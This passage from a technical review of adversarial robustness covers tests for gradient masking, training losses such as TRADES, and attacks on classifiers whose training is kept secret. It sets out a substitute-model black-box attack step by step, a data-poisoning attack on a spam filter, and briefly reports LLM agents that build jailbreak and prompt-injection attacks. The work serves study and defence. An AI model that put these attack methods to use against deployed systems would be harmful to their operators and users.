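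| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

PGD should fool a network at least as often as FGSM, because it can correct its direction after each step. If FGSM does better, PGD has probably got stuck. All five networks pass this test, including the one trained on FGSM images, which has learned to mislead only single-step attacks. That network classifies FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, and its accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% to 88.5% when Gomes doubled the attack's budget. A larger budget should never help the defender, so a researcher who varies the budget would notice the problem.

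Gomes also treats a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under stronger attacks as a warning sign. The gap alone doesn't establish masking, because an undefended network kept 43.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

If an attacker can change an image without limit, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker could turn every image into the same grey square. An attack that fails then is clearly broken. But this test catches only the most severe masking. Three of the four masked networks in the table pass it, and the fourth keeps just 4.0% accuracy.

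A white-box attack should also beat a gradient-free one, since the attacker has more information. The network with gradient clipping passes this test easily, with 11.5% accuracy under PGD and 41.0% under SPSA, yet AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. The test can miss masked gradients because a gradient-free attack can be so weak that even a badly hindered PGD beats it.

Transfer attacks can also help reveal masked gradients. According to *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, they often have a higher success rate against networks compressed by rounding than against uncompressed ones, which suggests masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector does not mask its gradients, since white-box attacks affect it strongly and transfer attacks hardly affect it. This is weaker evidence, because transfer attacks also fail when the substitute model differs too much from the target.

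The gradient-free test did uncover masking in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Kernel machines classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. The study included random-feature classifiers, which approximate the measure of similarity with thousands of random waves. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a classifier based on the Laplacian measure kept 84.6% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255. SPSA reduced it to 30.1%. On images of clothing, PGD was the stronger attack against a classifier based on the smoother Gaussian measure, as is normal, with 42.9% accuracy under PGD and 49.2% under SPSA.

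Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the Laplacian version's waves, some of which have extremely high frequencies. The high-frequency waves probably add tiny ripples to the loss that dominate its exact gradient. SPSA can pick up the broader slope because it compares the loss at two points a small distance apart. The masking appeared with both cross-entropy and squared error as the training loss.

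SPSA found no sign of masked gradients in the other kernel machines, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these are more robust than ordinary neural networks. One kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST under perturbations of up to 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained neural network. But all their attacks on images maximised cross-entropy. SPSA and PGD also gave similar results on the MMC network, where both maximised the same unsuitable loss. An attack with a margin-based loss would test the conclusion better.

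More steps should not make an attack weaker, because the attacker can keep the best image from the earlier steps. Accuracy that rises with more steps can therefore be a sign of masked gradients. Under plain PGD, one of the noisy networks that Eustratiadis and colleagues tested had 44.6% accuracy after ten steps and 46.0% after 100. That difference could be chance, but smoothing the loss reduced accuracy to 31.0%. Comparing step counts cannot detect a gradient of exactly zero, because PGD then stays in the same place however many steps it takes.

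Changing the attack loss should also make little difference to a robust network. If no permitted change to the input causes an error, an attack can't find one with any loss. The MMC network clearly fails this test. The test misses cases where the attack's search fails in the same way for every loss.

Some researchers check for masking by comparing the change in loss that the gradient predicts for a small step with the actual change. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a filter-based defence, reports close agreement between the two as evidence against masking. This check can expose zero or inaccurate gradients, but an accurate gradient can still lead PGD to a local maximum, as Mosbach and colleagues found with logit squeezing.

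### Does a smooth path mean a robust network?

Gomes also recommends a way to measure masking without a strong attack, which is to take the cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to the same image. The similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.72 for the network trained on PGD images, 0.48 for feature scatter, 0.12 for gradient clipping and 0.07 for the network trained on FGSM images. These scores separate the masked networks from the robust one. However, an undefended network scored 0.06, so a low score shows only that PGD changed direction.

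*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives another reason for caution about treating unstable gradients as a sign of masking. Durgule trained two identical small networks on images of clothing, one against PGD with a budget of 0.1 and the other with a budget of 0.2, then recorded every step of an attack with a budget of 0.1. At the start of the attack, the similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Yet the network trained at 0.2 was slightly more robust at a budget of 0.1 (75% against 73%) and far more robust at a budget of 0.2 (68% against 8%).

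Durgule also reports that the loss rose almost identically along the attack's path for both networks. But the loss curves come from the budget of 0.1, where the networks are about equally robust, so they are limited evidence about the 60-point gap in robustness, which appears only at 0.2. All the attacks were PGD on cross-entropy, so the results also can't rule out some masking in the network with unstable gradients.

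### A diagnosis from start to finish

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, shows how the tests and repairs work together. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds them all into one network. Classifiers attached to several layers then each score the classes.

An operation called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so the layer's top class has a score of 0. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score that any layer gives the class from all of that class's scores. The final score of a class is the third highest of its resulting scores, so one or two fooled layers should not decide the result.

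Two results gave good reason to take this defence seriously. It had held up well against AutoAttack, and when an attacker started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" with no limit on the change, the result had cat-like features. Researchers had seen such recognisable changes in robust networks before, and the cat-like features also suggested that the gradient was guiding the attack.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first plotted the loss around an image along two axes, one towards an adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was covered in spikes. When they held the defence's random alterations fixed, it became much smoother, although a significant local minimum remained. Averaging over many random draws also left a broad slope with only small spikes. Most of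 the roughness therefore came from the randomness, which suggested expectation over transformation (EOT) as a fix.

They then applied a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that checks the attack instead of the defence by retraining the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that fails to find one is too weak. The attack from the original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

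After both tests suggested masking, Zhang and colleagues built a stronger attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 images from each dataset with a budget of 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
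| The same, with more random draws, a margin-based loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from generating adversarial images on a copy of the model that averaged the layers' scores, then using them against the full defence. The copy replaces CrossMax in both the forward and backward passes, an approach that had weakened the attacks on PixelDefend and thermometer encoding.

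The attack loss mattered less. A separate attack using Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with EOT and the copy without CrossMax, reached 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Switching losses at the outset would probably not have exposed the masking, because the randomness and CrossMax obstructed the search under any loss.

Attacks need checking too. The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues overstated the damage because their attack ran in several stages and applied the limit on changes to the image to each stage separately. The total change could therefore reach ten times the limit. Fort found the error. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images from their PGD attack and tested them against the original defence with a separate program.

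### Can a program do the checking?

After breaking thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The designers of nearly all thirteen had tried adaptive attacks, often by reusing one that had broken an earlier defence. No single strategy would have broken them all. The necessary techniques already existed, and the hard part was working out which component of a defence mattered and which loss suited it. The result for "Ensemble everything everywhere" supports this view for fixed procedures, since the adapted attack was far stronger than AutoAttack.

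A program can still help decide which networks need closer study. *Auto-ART* screens for masking before it runs attacks that take a lot of computation, and 92% of its flags were correct. This figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the program missed, which matters more to anyone relying on it to rule out masking.

Agents built on large language models can go further, because they can read a defence's code, write an attack and revise it if it fails. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises and 51 implementations from real research code. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The best agent on real code broke 21%. Giving the agents a paper that described a successful attack did not significantly improve the results.

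Those agents used models that are now well out of date. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents proposed an algorithm, tested it and built on the results without human help. Tramèr and colleagues thought no program could do this kind of tuning, and *Claudini* recommends it as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. But its results concern jailbreaks and prompt injection, so they don't show how often such agents would find the flaw in an image defence with masked gradients.

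## When does the training loss bring robustness that survives stronger attacks?

MMC and most of the other losses that failed under stronger attacks are computed only on unaltered images. Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked images, and the resulting robustness has largely survived stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues' method produced a CIFAR-10 network with a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, which AutoAttack lowered only to 44.04%.

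### Adversarial training as a choice of loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues minimise the average of the highest loss that an attacker can reach around each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The function $L$ can still be cross-entropy, but the developer evaluates it on the changed images instead of the originals. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images.

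Unlike the MMC loss, the worst-case loss accounts for how far an attacker can move an image's features. It is low only if no permitted change makes the model misclassify the image. If the cross-entropy stays below $\ln 2$ for every permitted change, the image has no adversarial example within the budget, so an attack fails whichever loss it uses.

In practice PGD may miss the highest loss, and a low loss on the training images doesn't guarantee one on new images. Training against a weak attack can make the method fail, as it did for the FGSM-trained network in Gomes's tests. The network also has to be large enough. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting strong attacks takes much more capacity than classifying unaltered images, because the boundary between classes has to avoid a whole region around each image.

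### The TRADES loss

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) divides the errors under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the network already misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but an attacker can push across a class boundary. The paper's training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

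The first term is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. This term penalises the largest change in the network's probabilities that an attacker can cause. The constant $\beta$ weights this penalty. *SORA* (2026) sets $\beta$ to 6, the value recommended for CIFAR-10, and searches for the largest change with ten steps of PGD on the divergence.

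Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, with the first class correct, and an attack changes them to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The cross-entropy on the original image is 0.22 and the divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.39, so with $\beta = 6$ the TRADES loss is 2.58. Standard adversarial training would use only the cross-entropy on the attacked image, which is 0.92.

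The correct label appears only in the first term. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, the second term still trains it to give the attacked image the same wrong answer. A later method, MART, puts more weight on misclassified images.

*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for adversarial images from earlier passes through the training data. In a small two-dimensional example, Mahdi and colleagues noticed that a network adjusting to new adversarial inputs started to misclassify those from the previous pass. For each old adversarial image, the penalty is the divergence between the network's probabilities on that image and on the original, multiplied by $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the true class's probability on the adversarial image. Images that the network now classifies correctly and confidently therefore contribute little. Mahdi and colleagues report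 that adding the penalty to TRADES improved both ordinary and robust accuracy.

### Separate losses for attacker and defender

In TRADES and standard adversarial training, the attack maximises the same function that the developer minimises. Robey and colleagues argue that this weakens the training attack, because a correct prediction can have a higher cross-entropy than an error. In their method, a multi-targeted attack looks for the image with the lowest margin, and the developer minimises the cross-entropy on that image. They call this a non-zero-sum game because the attacker's gain no longer equals the developer's loss.

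The table shows their results for one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy that any of their five attacks produced. The best checkpoint is the version of the network that did best on held-out images during training.

| Training method | Unaltered images, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
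|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| Separate losses, 10 attack steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| Separate losses, 20 attack steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Separate losses help most at the end of training. With the other methods, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as training continues, which is called robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues attribute this to the attack loss. But their attack also takes ten steps for each of the nine wrong classes, or 90 steps per image, compared with ten for the other methods. Testing a cross-entropy attack with nine restarts would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra search.

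At the best checkpoint, the gain is at most two percentage points. This fits the results of the earlier attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network, where accuracy was 44.75% under attack with cross-entropy and 44.28% with targeted DLR. If attacks using cross-entropy already find nearly all the adversarial examples on such a network, training with a better attack loss cannot add many more.

### How much does the form of the loss add?

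MMC gives the clearest contrast between changing the loss function and adding adversarial examples. When Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack, a network trained with MMC alone had 0% accuracy, while one that combined MMC with adversarial training had 43.48%. The table compares the adversarially trained network with two others at nearly identical budgets.

| Training method | Architecture | Reported | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
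|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| MMC with adversarial training | ResNet-32 | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.48% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.08% |

Judging by the reported figures, MMC had improved adversarial training by eight points, but the advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. MMC still made cross-entropy attacks overestimate the network's robustness by more than 13 points. The MMC network was also much smaller, so the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit from the loss. In a comparison that used the same architecture with and without guided complement entropy, that loss added only 0.07 points to adversarial training.

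TRADES was nine points ahead of standard adversarial training on the same architecture, but the developers of the two networks also trained them differently in other ways. Rice and colleagues used standard adversarial training but stopped before robust overfitting set in. In Croce and Hein's tests, their network kept 53.42% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the TRADES network, but it was also twice as wide. In Robey and colleagues' comparison on a single architecture, TRADES had no advantage at the best checkpoint.

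More recent comparisons favour new losses somewhat more. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares the two methods for fine-tuning pretrained networks. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with network size, but the two methods were about equal on networks built around attention, the mechanism used in language models. TRADES uses more memory, because existing implementations store the network's computations for both the unaltered and the attacked image.

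*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares TRADES with adversarial versions of comp-sum losses, a family that includes cross-entropy. Both methods used the same wide networks and training procedure, with no extra data, and the results are averages over three runs. The new losses gave higher accuracy than TRADES on both unaltered and attacked images, with a similar amount of computation. Because the setup was shared, this is better evidence that the form of the loss explains the improvement than a comparison between separately published networks would be.

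*Generalist++* (2025) reports a larger gain on ResNet-18, with 46.07% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 40.32% for TRADES. Its method combines networks trained on unaltered images with others trained on adversarial ones, so it changes more than the loss. The TRADES network in this comparison classified 87.88% of unaltered images correctly, six points more than Robey and colleagues' version, which suggests that it used a low $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ would probably have made the TRADES network more robust and narrowed the gap.

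Extra training data has helped more than any of these changes to the loss. On one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.53% for a 2019 network to 63.44% in 2021 and 67.31% in 2023. All three networks used TRADES or a close variant. The 2019 network added unlabelled real images, and the later two added synthetic images.

Synthetic data also accounts for much of the progress at the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In a snapshot reproduced by Carlini, with entries up to 2024, the top two CIFAR-10 networks reach 71.07% and 70.69%. Both were trained on 50 million synthetic images, and the top entry's contribution was a better architecture.

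These high scores don't depend on one attack loss. Robey and colleagues used a 30-step attack on the margin against nine leading networks, and the results were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's.

### Gradient masking in TRADES

Adversarial training can still mask gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. One network had 24.41% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack.

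Switching Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the second network's accuracy only from 19.24% to 18.85%, while Square Attack, which needs no gradient, lowered it to 12.15%. The loss around the network's input images was so jagged that gradient steps failed with either loss.

Li and colleagues counted a network as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks for each combination of $\beta$ and batch size (the number of images per weight update). The table shows how many of the ten were masked.

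| $\beta$ | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Large weight updates made masking more likely. With $\beta = 3$ and a batch size of 128, all ten networks showed masking at a learning rate of 0.05 and none did at 0.01. Masking was also more likely on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-10, it appeared in one of six networks at $\beta = 1$ and in none at higher values.

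This dependence on settings explains why *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) could conclude that TRADES doesn't mask gradients. The released CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested also shows no sign of gradient masking, since its accuracy was higher under Square Attack (59.43%) than under any of the gradient-based attacks. *Auto-ART* lists the safety of TRADES among the contradictions in the literature and attributes the disagreement to these settings.

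Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the divergence term, which resembles adversarial logit pairing. The training attack pushes apart the network's outputs on two versions of an image, and training pulls them back together. The network can lower this term by making the attack fail, without becoming robust. When masking began, the weight gradient of the divergence term spiked while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. Sometimes the network classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones. However, this account doesn't explain why masking is most common at low values of $\beta$, where the divergence term has the least weight.

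Their remedy is to check every pass through the training data for an attack that has stalled. They use the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\, \big\langle x + \delta - x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k) \big\rangle$$

Here $x^k$ is the image after $k$ attack steps. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it kept its current slope. A value near zero means that following the gradient further would raise the loss very little, while a high value means that the attack has not converged.

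If FOSC exceeds a threshold, the developer rejects that version of the network and adds random noise to the images in the next ten batches. The noise causes large weight updates that can move the network out of the jagged region. Li and colleagues got the idea from networks that had recovered on their own after an unusually large update. For the seeds that had produced masked networks, this method raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, almost the same as the 20.09% for unmasked networks.

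Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50% at the same time. A developer choosing settings by PGD accuracy would therefore have preferred the masked networks.

### Does minimising the loss minimise errors?

A low training loss doesn't guarantee few errors, even with a perfect search for the worst input. A loss is consistent if minimising its average also minimises the error rate. Most of the theory covers two classes, labelled $y = -1$ and $y = +1$. The classifier computes one score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign, and the loss is a function $\phi$ of $y f(x)$, which serves as the margin.

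Many convex losses are consistent when there is no attacker, including the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$ (cross-entropy for two classes). Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss is consistent for every data distribution once an attacker can change the inputs.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a short counterexample. Two equally common classes have the same distribution over a small region, within which the attacker can move any input to any other point. The best possible classifier predicts one class everywhere and is wrong half the time. A score of zero everywhere achieves the lowest possible logistic loss, $\ln 2$, or about 0.693.

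Suppose the score is 0.01 at the centre of the region and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker can always move the input to a point where the score has the wrong sign, so the error rate is 100%. But the worst-case logistic loss is only 0.698, and it approaches the minimum as the scores shrink towards zero.

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a continuous loss that never increases with the margin and falls to zero is consistent under attack exactly when

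$$\inf_{\alpha} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)\big) < \phi(0)$$

The left side is the lowest average loss for an input equally likely to belong to either class. If the condition holds, a clearly positive or clearly negative score gives such an input a lower average loss than a score of zero, so minimising the loss keeps scores away from zero, where an attacker can easily change their sign. With a convex loss, no score gives such an input a lower average loss than zero does.

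One loss that meets the condition is a ramp, $\phi(\alpha) = \min(1, \max(1-\alpha, 0))$. A score of 0 gives a loss of 1, while a score of 1 gives a loss of 0 or 1 depending on the label, which averages 0.5. A sigmoid shifted to the right also meets the condition, as Meunier and colleagues had conjectured. But the ramp is flat wherever the prediction is wrong, so images the network misclassifies contribute no gradient during training.

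Meunier and colleagues had proved that shifted losses are calibrated, a weaker property than consistency that considers one input at a time. Calibration and consistency are equivalent in ordinary classification, but *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) showed that under attack a calibrated loss need not be consistent, because the best score at one input can depend on the scores at nearby inputs. Some disagreements between papers come from different rules for counting a score of exactly zero. If it counts as an error for both classes, convex losses fail even without an attacker.

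Convex losses can still work for particular data. Meunier and colleagues proved that if some classifier makes no errors under attack, every loss that is calibrated in ordinary classification is also consistent under attack. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) extended this to data with unavoidable errors. For distributions with a density, a convex loss is consistent under attack exactly when the best classifier under attack is essentially unique. If the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, this condition holds when the attack budget is less than half the distance between their means.

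A change of 8/255 rarely affects what a person sees in a photograph, so a classifier with almost no errors under attack should exist. Convexity therefore probably doesn't explain why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays near 70%. The theorems also assume that training can produce any function and reaches the lowest possible loss, neither of which is true of real networks.

The separate losses of Robey and colleagues don't avoid this problem. With two classes, cross-entropy falls whenever the margin rises, so the input that maximises cross-entropy also minimises the margin. Their method then becomes ordinary adversarial training, and the counterexample applies to it too.

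### Losses with a guarantee

PGD gives only a lower bound on the highest loss within the budget. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel may take and calculates, for every neuron, a range that contains all the values it could reach. If a neuron computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1.

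At the last layer, this gives the lowest possible logit for the true class and the highest for every other class. The training loss is the cross-entropy of these worst-case logits. If the true class's logit is at least 3 and no other can exceed 2, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. If another class's logit could reach 4, the method can't certify the image, even if no single input produces both extremes.

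Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained with a refinement of this method. Its designers had reported 96.38% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 93.96%. The network has a verified lower bound of 93.32%, so no attack could reduce its accuracy by more than another 0.64 points, whatever loss the attack used. It was the most robust of the nine MNIST networks they tested.

Certified training is harder on larger images and networks, because the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they provide little information about what an attacker could achieve. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. The guarantee also depends on correct software. According to *Auto-ART*, a benchmark called SoundnessBench revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

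## Does it help to keep the training loss secret?

Keeping the training loss secret is meant to lead attackers to choose a poor loss for their attack. This takes less computation than adversarial or certified training, which aim to make the attacker's choice of loss irrelevant.

The case for secrecy is that researchers who broke earlier defences often began by reading the paper or the code. Tramèr and colleagues defeated the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) network by minimising the distance to a wrong class's centre, an idea they took from the defence. An attacker who didn't know about the centres might have run PGD on cross-entropy, which had almost no effect on one such network, and given up. Secrecy could also force a more persistent attacker to use more time, computation and queries.

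### Attackers who have the weights

The finished classifier computes only scores and a decision, not the training loss, which requires the correct label for the image. An attacker who has the weights can compute the same scores and attack the margin between them, whatever loss was used to train the classifier.

An attacker needed to know little about the MMC network to break it almost completely with DLR, a loss that is not tailored to any one defence. Secrecy would have delayed an attacker who had tried only cross-entropy by about the time needed to run the attack again with a second loss.

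Trying several losses is a good strategy for an attacker because only one has to work on each image. If cross-entropy fools a network on 40 of 100 images and the margin loss fools it on 50, an attacker who runs both succeeds on at least 50, and on 90 if the two groups don't overlap. Attacking with five losses takes about five times as much computation as attacking with one.

Some training settings, such as the temperature used to train a distilled network, are not recorded in the finished model. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on distillation used the temperature, so hiding it might have hindered them. But neither their margin-based attack nor Yu and Xu's rescaling needs it.

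A defender could also hide the vectors used to turn the network's outputs into a class, such as the MMC centres or Saito and Roy's codewords. Someone who sees 128 outputs but not the codewords can't tell which class the network has predicted. However, the program that runs the classifier needs the codewords, so a white-box attacker has them by definition. A defender who keeps them on a separate server is hiding part of the model as well as its training loss.

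Even then, an attacker with some labelled images could probably work out the centres. MMC training pulls all images of a class towards one point, so the average features of a few dozen of them should lie close to it. Mustafa and colleagues found that the prototype defence performed as well with an ordinary softmax layer as with its own rule of choosing the nearest prototype, so it doesn't depend on that rule.

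An attacker who knows a defence fully can still choose a poor loss. Hu and colleagues attacked their own detector using a sum of four loss terms, two of which had no usable derivatives. Tramèr and colleagues considered this loss far too complicated to optimise, and suspected that the first term would outweigh the others.

### What a mismatched loss costs the attacker

Mustafa and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing their training loss. They ran ten-step PGD on cross-entropy alone, then on cross-entropy plus the prototype loss. On CIFAR-10, adding the prototype loss to the attack lowered accuracy from 27.2% to 27.09% for a network trained without adversarial examples, from 42.5% to 41.32% for one also trained on FGSM images, and from 46.7% to 44.75% for one also trained on PGD images. These differences are tiny compared with the effect of a more thorough search, which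 lowered the accuracy of a network trained with the prototype loss to below 1% without using that loss in the attack.

Knowledge of the loss seems to matter more for MMC, where the designers' PGD attack on the training loss did far more damage than Croce and Hein's attack on cross-entropy. The two attacks differ in other ways, but this is the best evidence that an attacker who doesn't know the loss can be badly misled. However, the training loss was also a poor loss to attack with, and a generic alternative did more damage than either.

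In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to the training data so that the resulting model makes more mistakes. Attackers have to predict how training will respond, so knowing the training loss should help them more than it would help someone attacking a finished classifier. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked a linear spam filter trained on emails from Enron. Adding 3% poisoned data raised its error rate from 3% to as much as 24%, even though the defender first removed examples that looked suspicious.

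Koh and colleagues then tested attacks designed for the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, against a defender who trained with the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the score for the correct label. The attacks remained effective, except when the defender filtered the data by loss. This filter trains a preliminary model on all the data and discards the examples with the highest loss under that model. A poisoned example therefore survives only if its loss is below a cut-off, and changing the loss function can push it above. Koh and colleagues advise attackers to allow for this by choosing examples with a lower loss than the filter seems to require.

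The loss filter benefits from the mismatch because it computes a loss on the attacker's examples and acts on the result. An ordinary image classifier doesn't do this once it is in use. A detector that rejects inputs based on a hidden statistic would be more like the loss filter, but an attacker who can submit inputs would see which ones it rejects.

### Attackers who train a substitute

Without the weights, an attacker can't compute the target's gradient for any loss, known or secret. Papernot and colleagues got around this with a substitute model, using only the labels that the target returned:

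1. Collect a small set of suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Submit them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on the labelled images, with any architecture and loss that suit the task.
4. Make a new image from each existing one with the formula below.
5. Have the target label the new images, retrain the substitute on the larger set, and repeat for several rounds.
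6. Run a gradient-based attack on the substitute and submit the resulting images to the target.

The new images in step 4 are

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{\ell}(x)\big)$$

where $F_\ell$ is the substitute's output for the label $\ell$ that the target gave, and $\lambda$ is a step size, usually 0.1. The step moves each image in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's answer there says a lot about where its class boundaries lie. Images made by adding random noise did not work: the substitutes failed to learn from them.

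None of these steps uses the target's training loss. The attacker chooses both the substitute's training loss and the attack loss, and the attack works if the substitute and the target make similar mistakes.

Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier trained by MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for its customers and disclosed neither the architecture nor the training algorithm. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images and 36 hours later got access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. Starting from 150 images, they trained a substitute classifier for six rounds and used FGSM with a budget of 0.3 to generate adversarial images against it. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of these images.

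The substitute had only 81.20% accuracy. Another, whose training started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, had 67.00% accuracy, yet 78.72% of the adversarial images made with it fooled the target. A substitute doesn't have to classify well, as long as its boundaries resemble the target's in the places that matter for the attack.

Classifiers that Amazon and Google trained on the same digits misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial images after only 800 queries. The substitute in this attack was logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Amazon's classifier was also a logistic regression, according to its documentation, but the researchers never found out what method Google used.

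The experiments used early services, an easy dataset and a large budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages also include images that the targets would have misclassified without an attack, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for Amazon and Google. Even so, the results make it unlikely that an attacker must know how the target was trained.

Attacks built on a substitute model also work against networks with masked gradients. Papernot and colleagues distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled networks, but succeeded at every temperature when run on a substitute. The substitute had learned the distilled network's labels without its oversized logits, so its gradients were intact.

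They repeated the comparison with networks trained on FGSM images. The table shows how often the target misclassified adversarial images from each source.

| Budget in training | Budget of the attack | FGSM on the target | FGSM on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

For the network trained with the smaller budget, attacks computed on the substitute were stronger than attacks computed from the target's own gradients, which is a sign of gradient masking. Training with the larger budget stopped the transfer attack at that budget. FGSM is a weak attack, so the 1.31% does not show that the network trained with the larger budget was robust.

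Attacks are usually weaker when they are transferred from another network. On CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD on other networks and tested the resulting images on an adversarially trained version of their own. Its accuracy was 88.80% on images from an ordinary network and 71.72% on images from the network of Mądry and colleagues, compared with 49.10% when PGD was run with the target's own weights. None of the other networks had been trained on the target's outputs, which would probably have made the attacks stronger. Still, hiding the weights weakened the attack far more than hiding the prototype loss did.

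### Secret losses and secret keys

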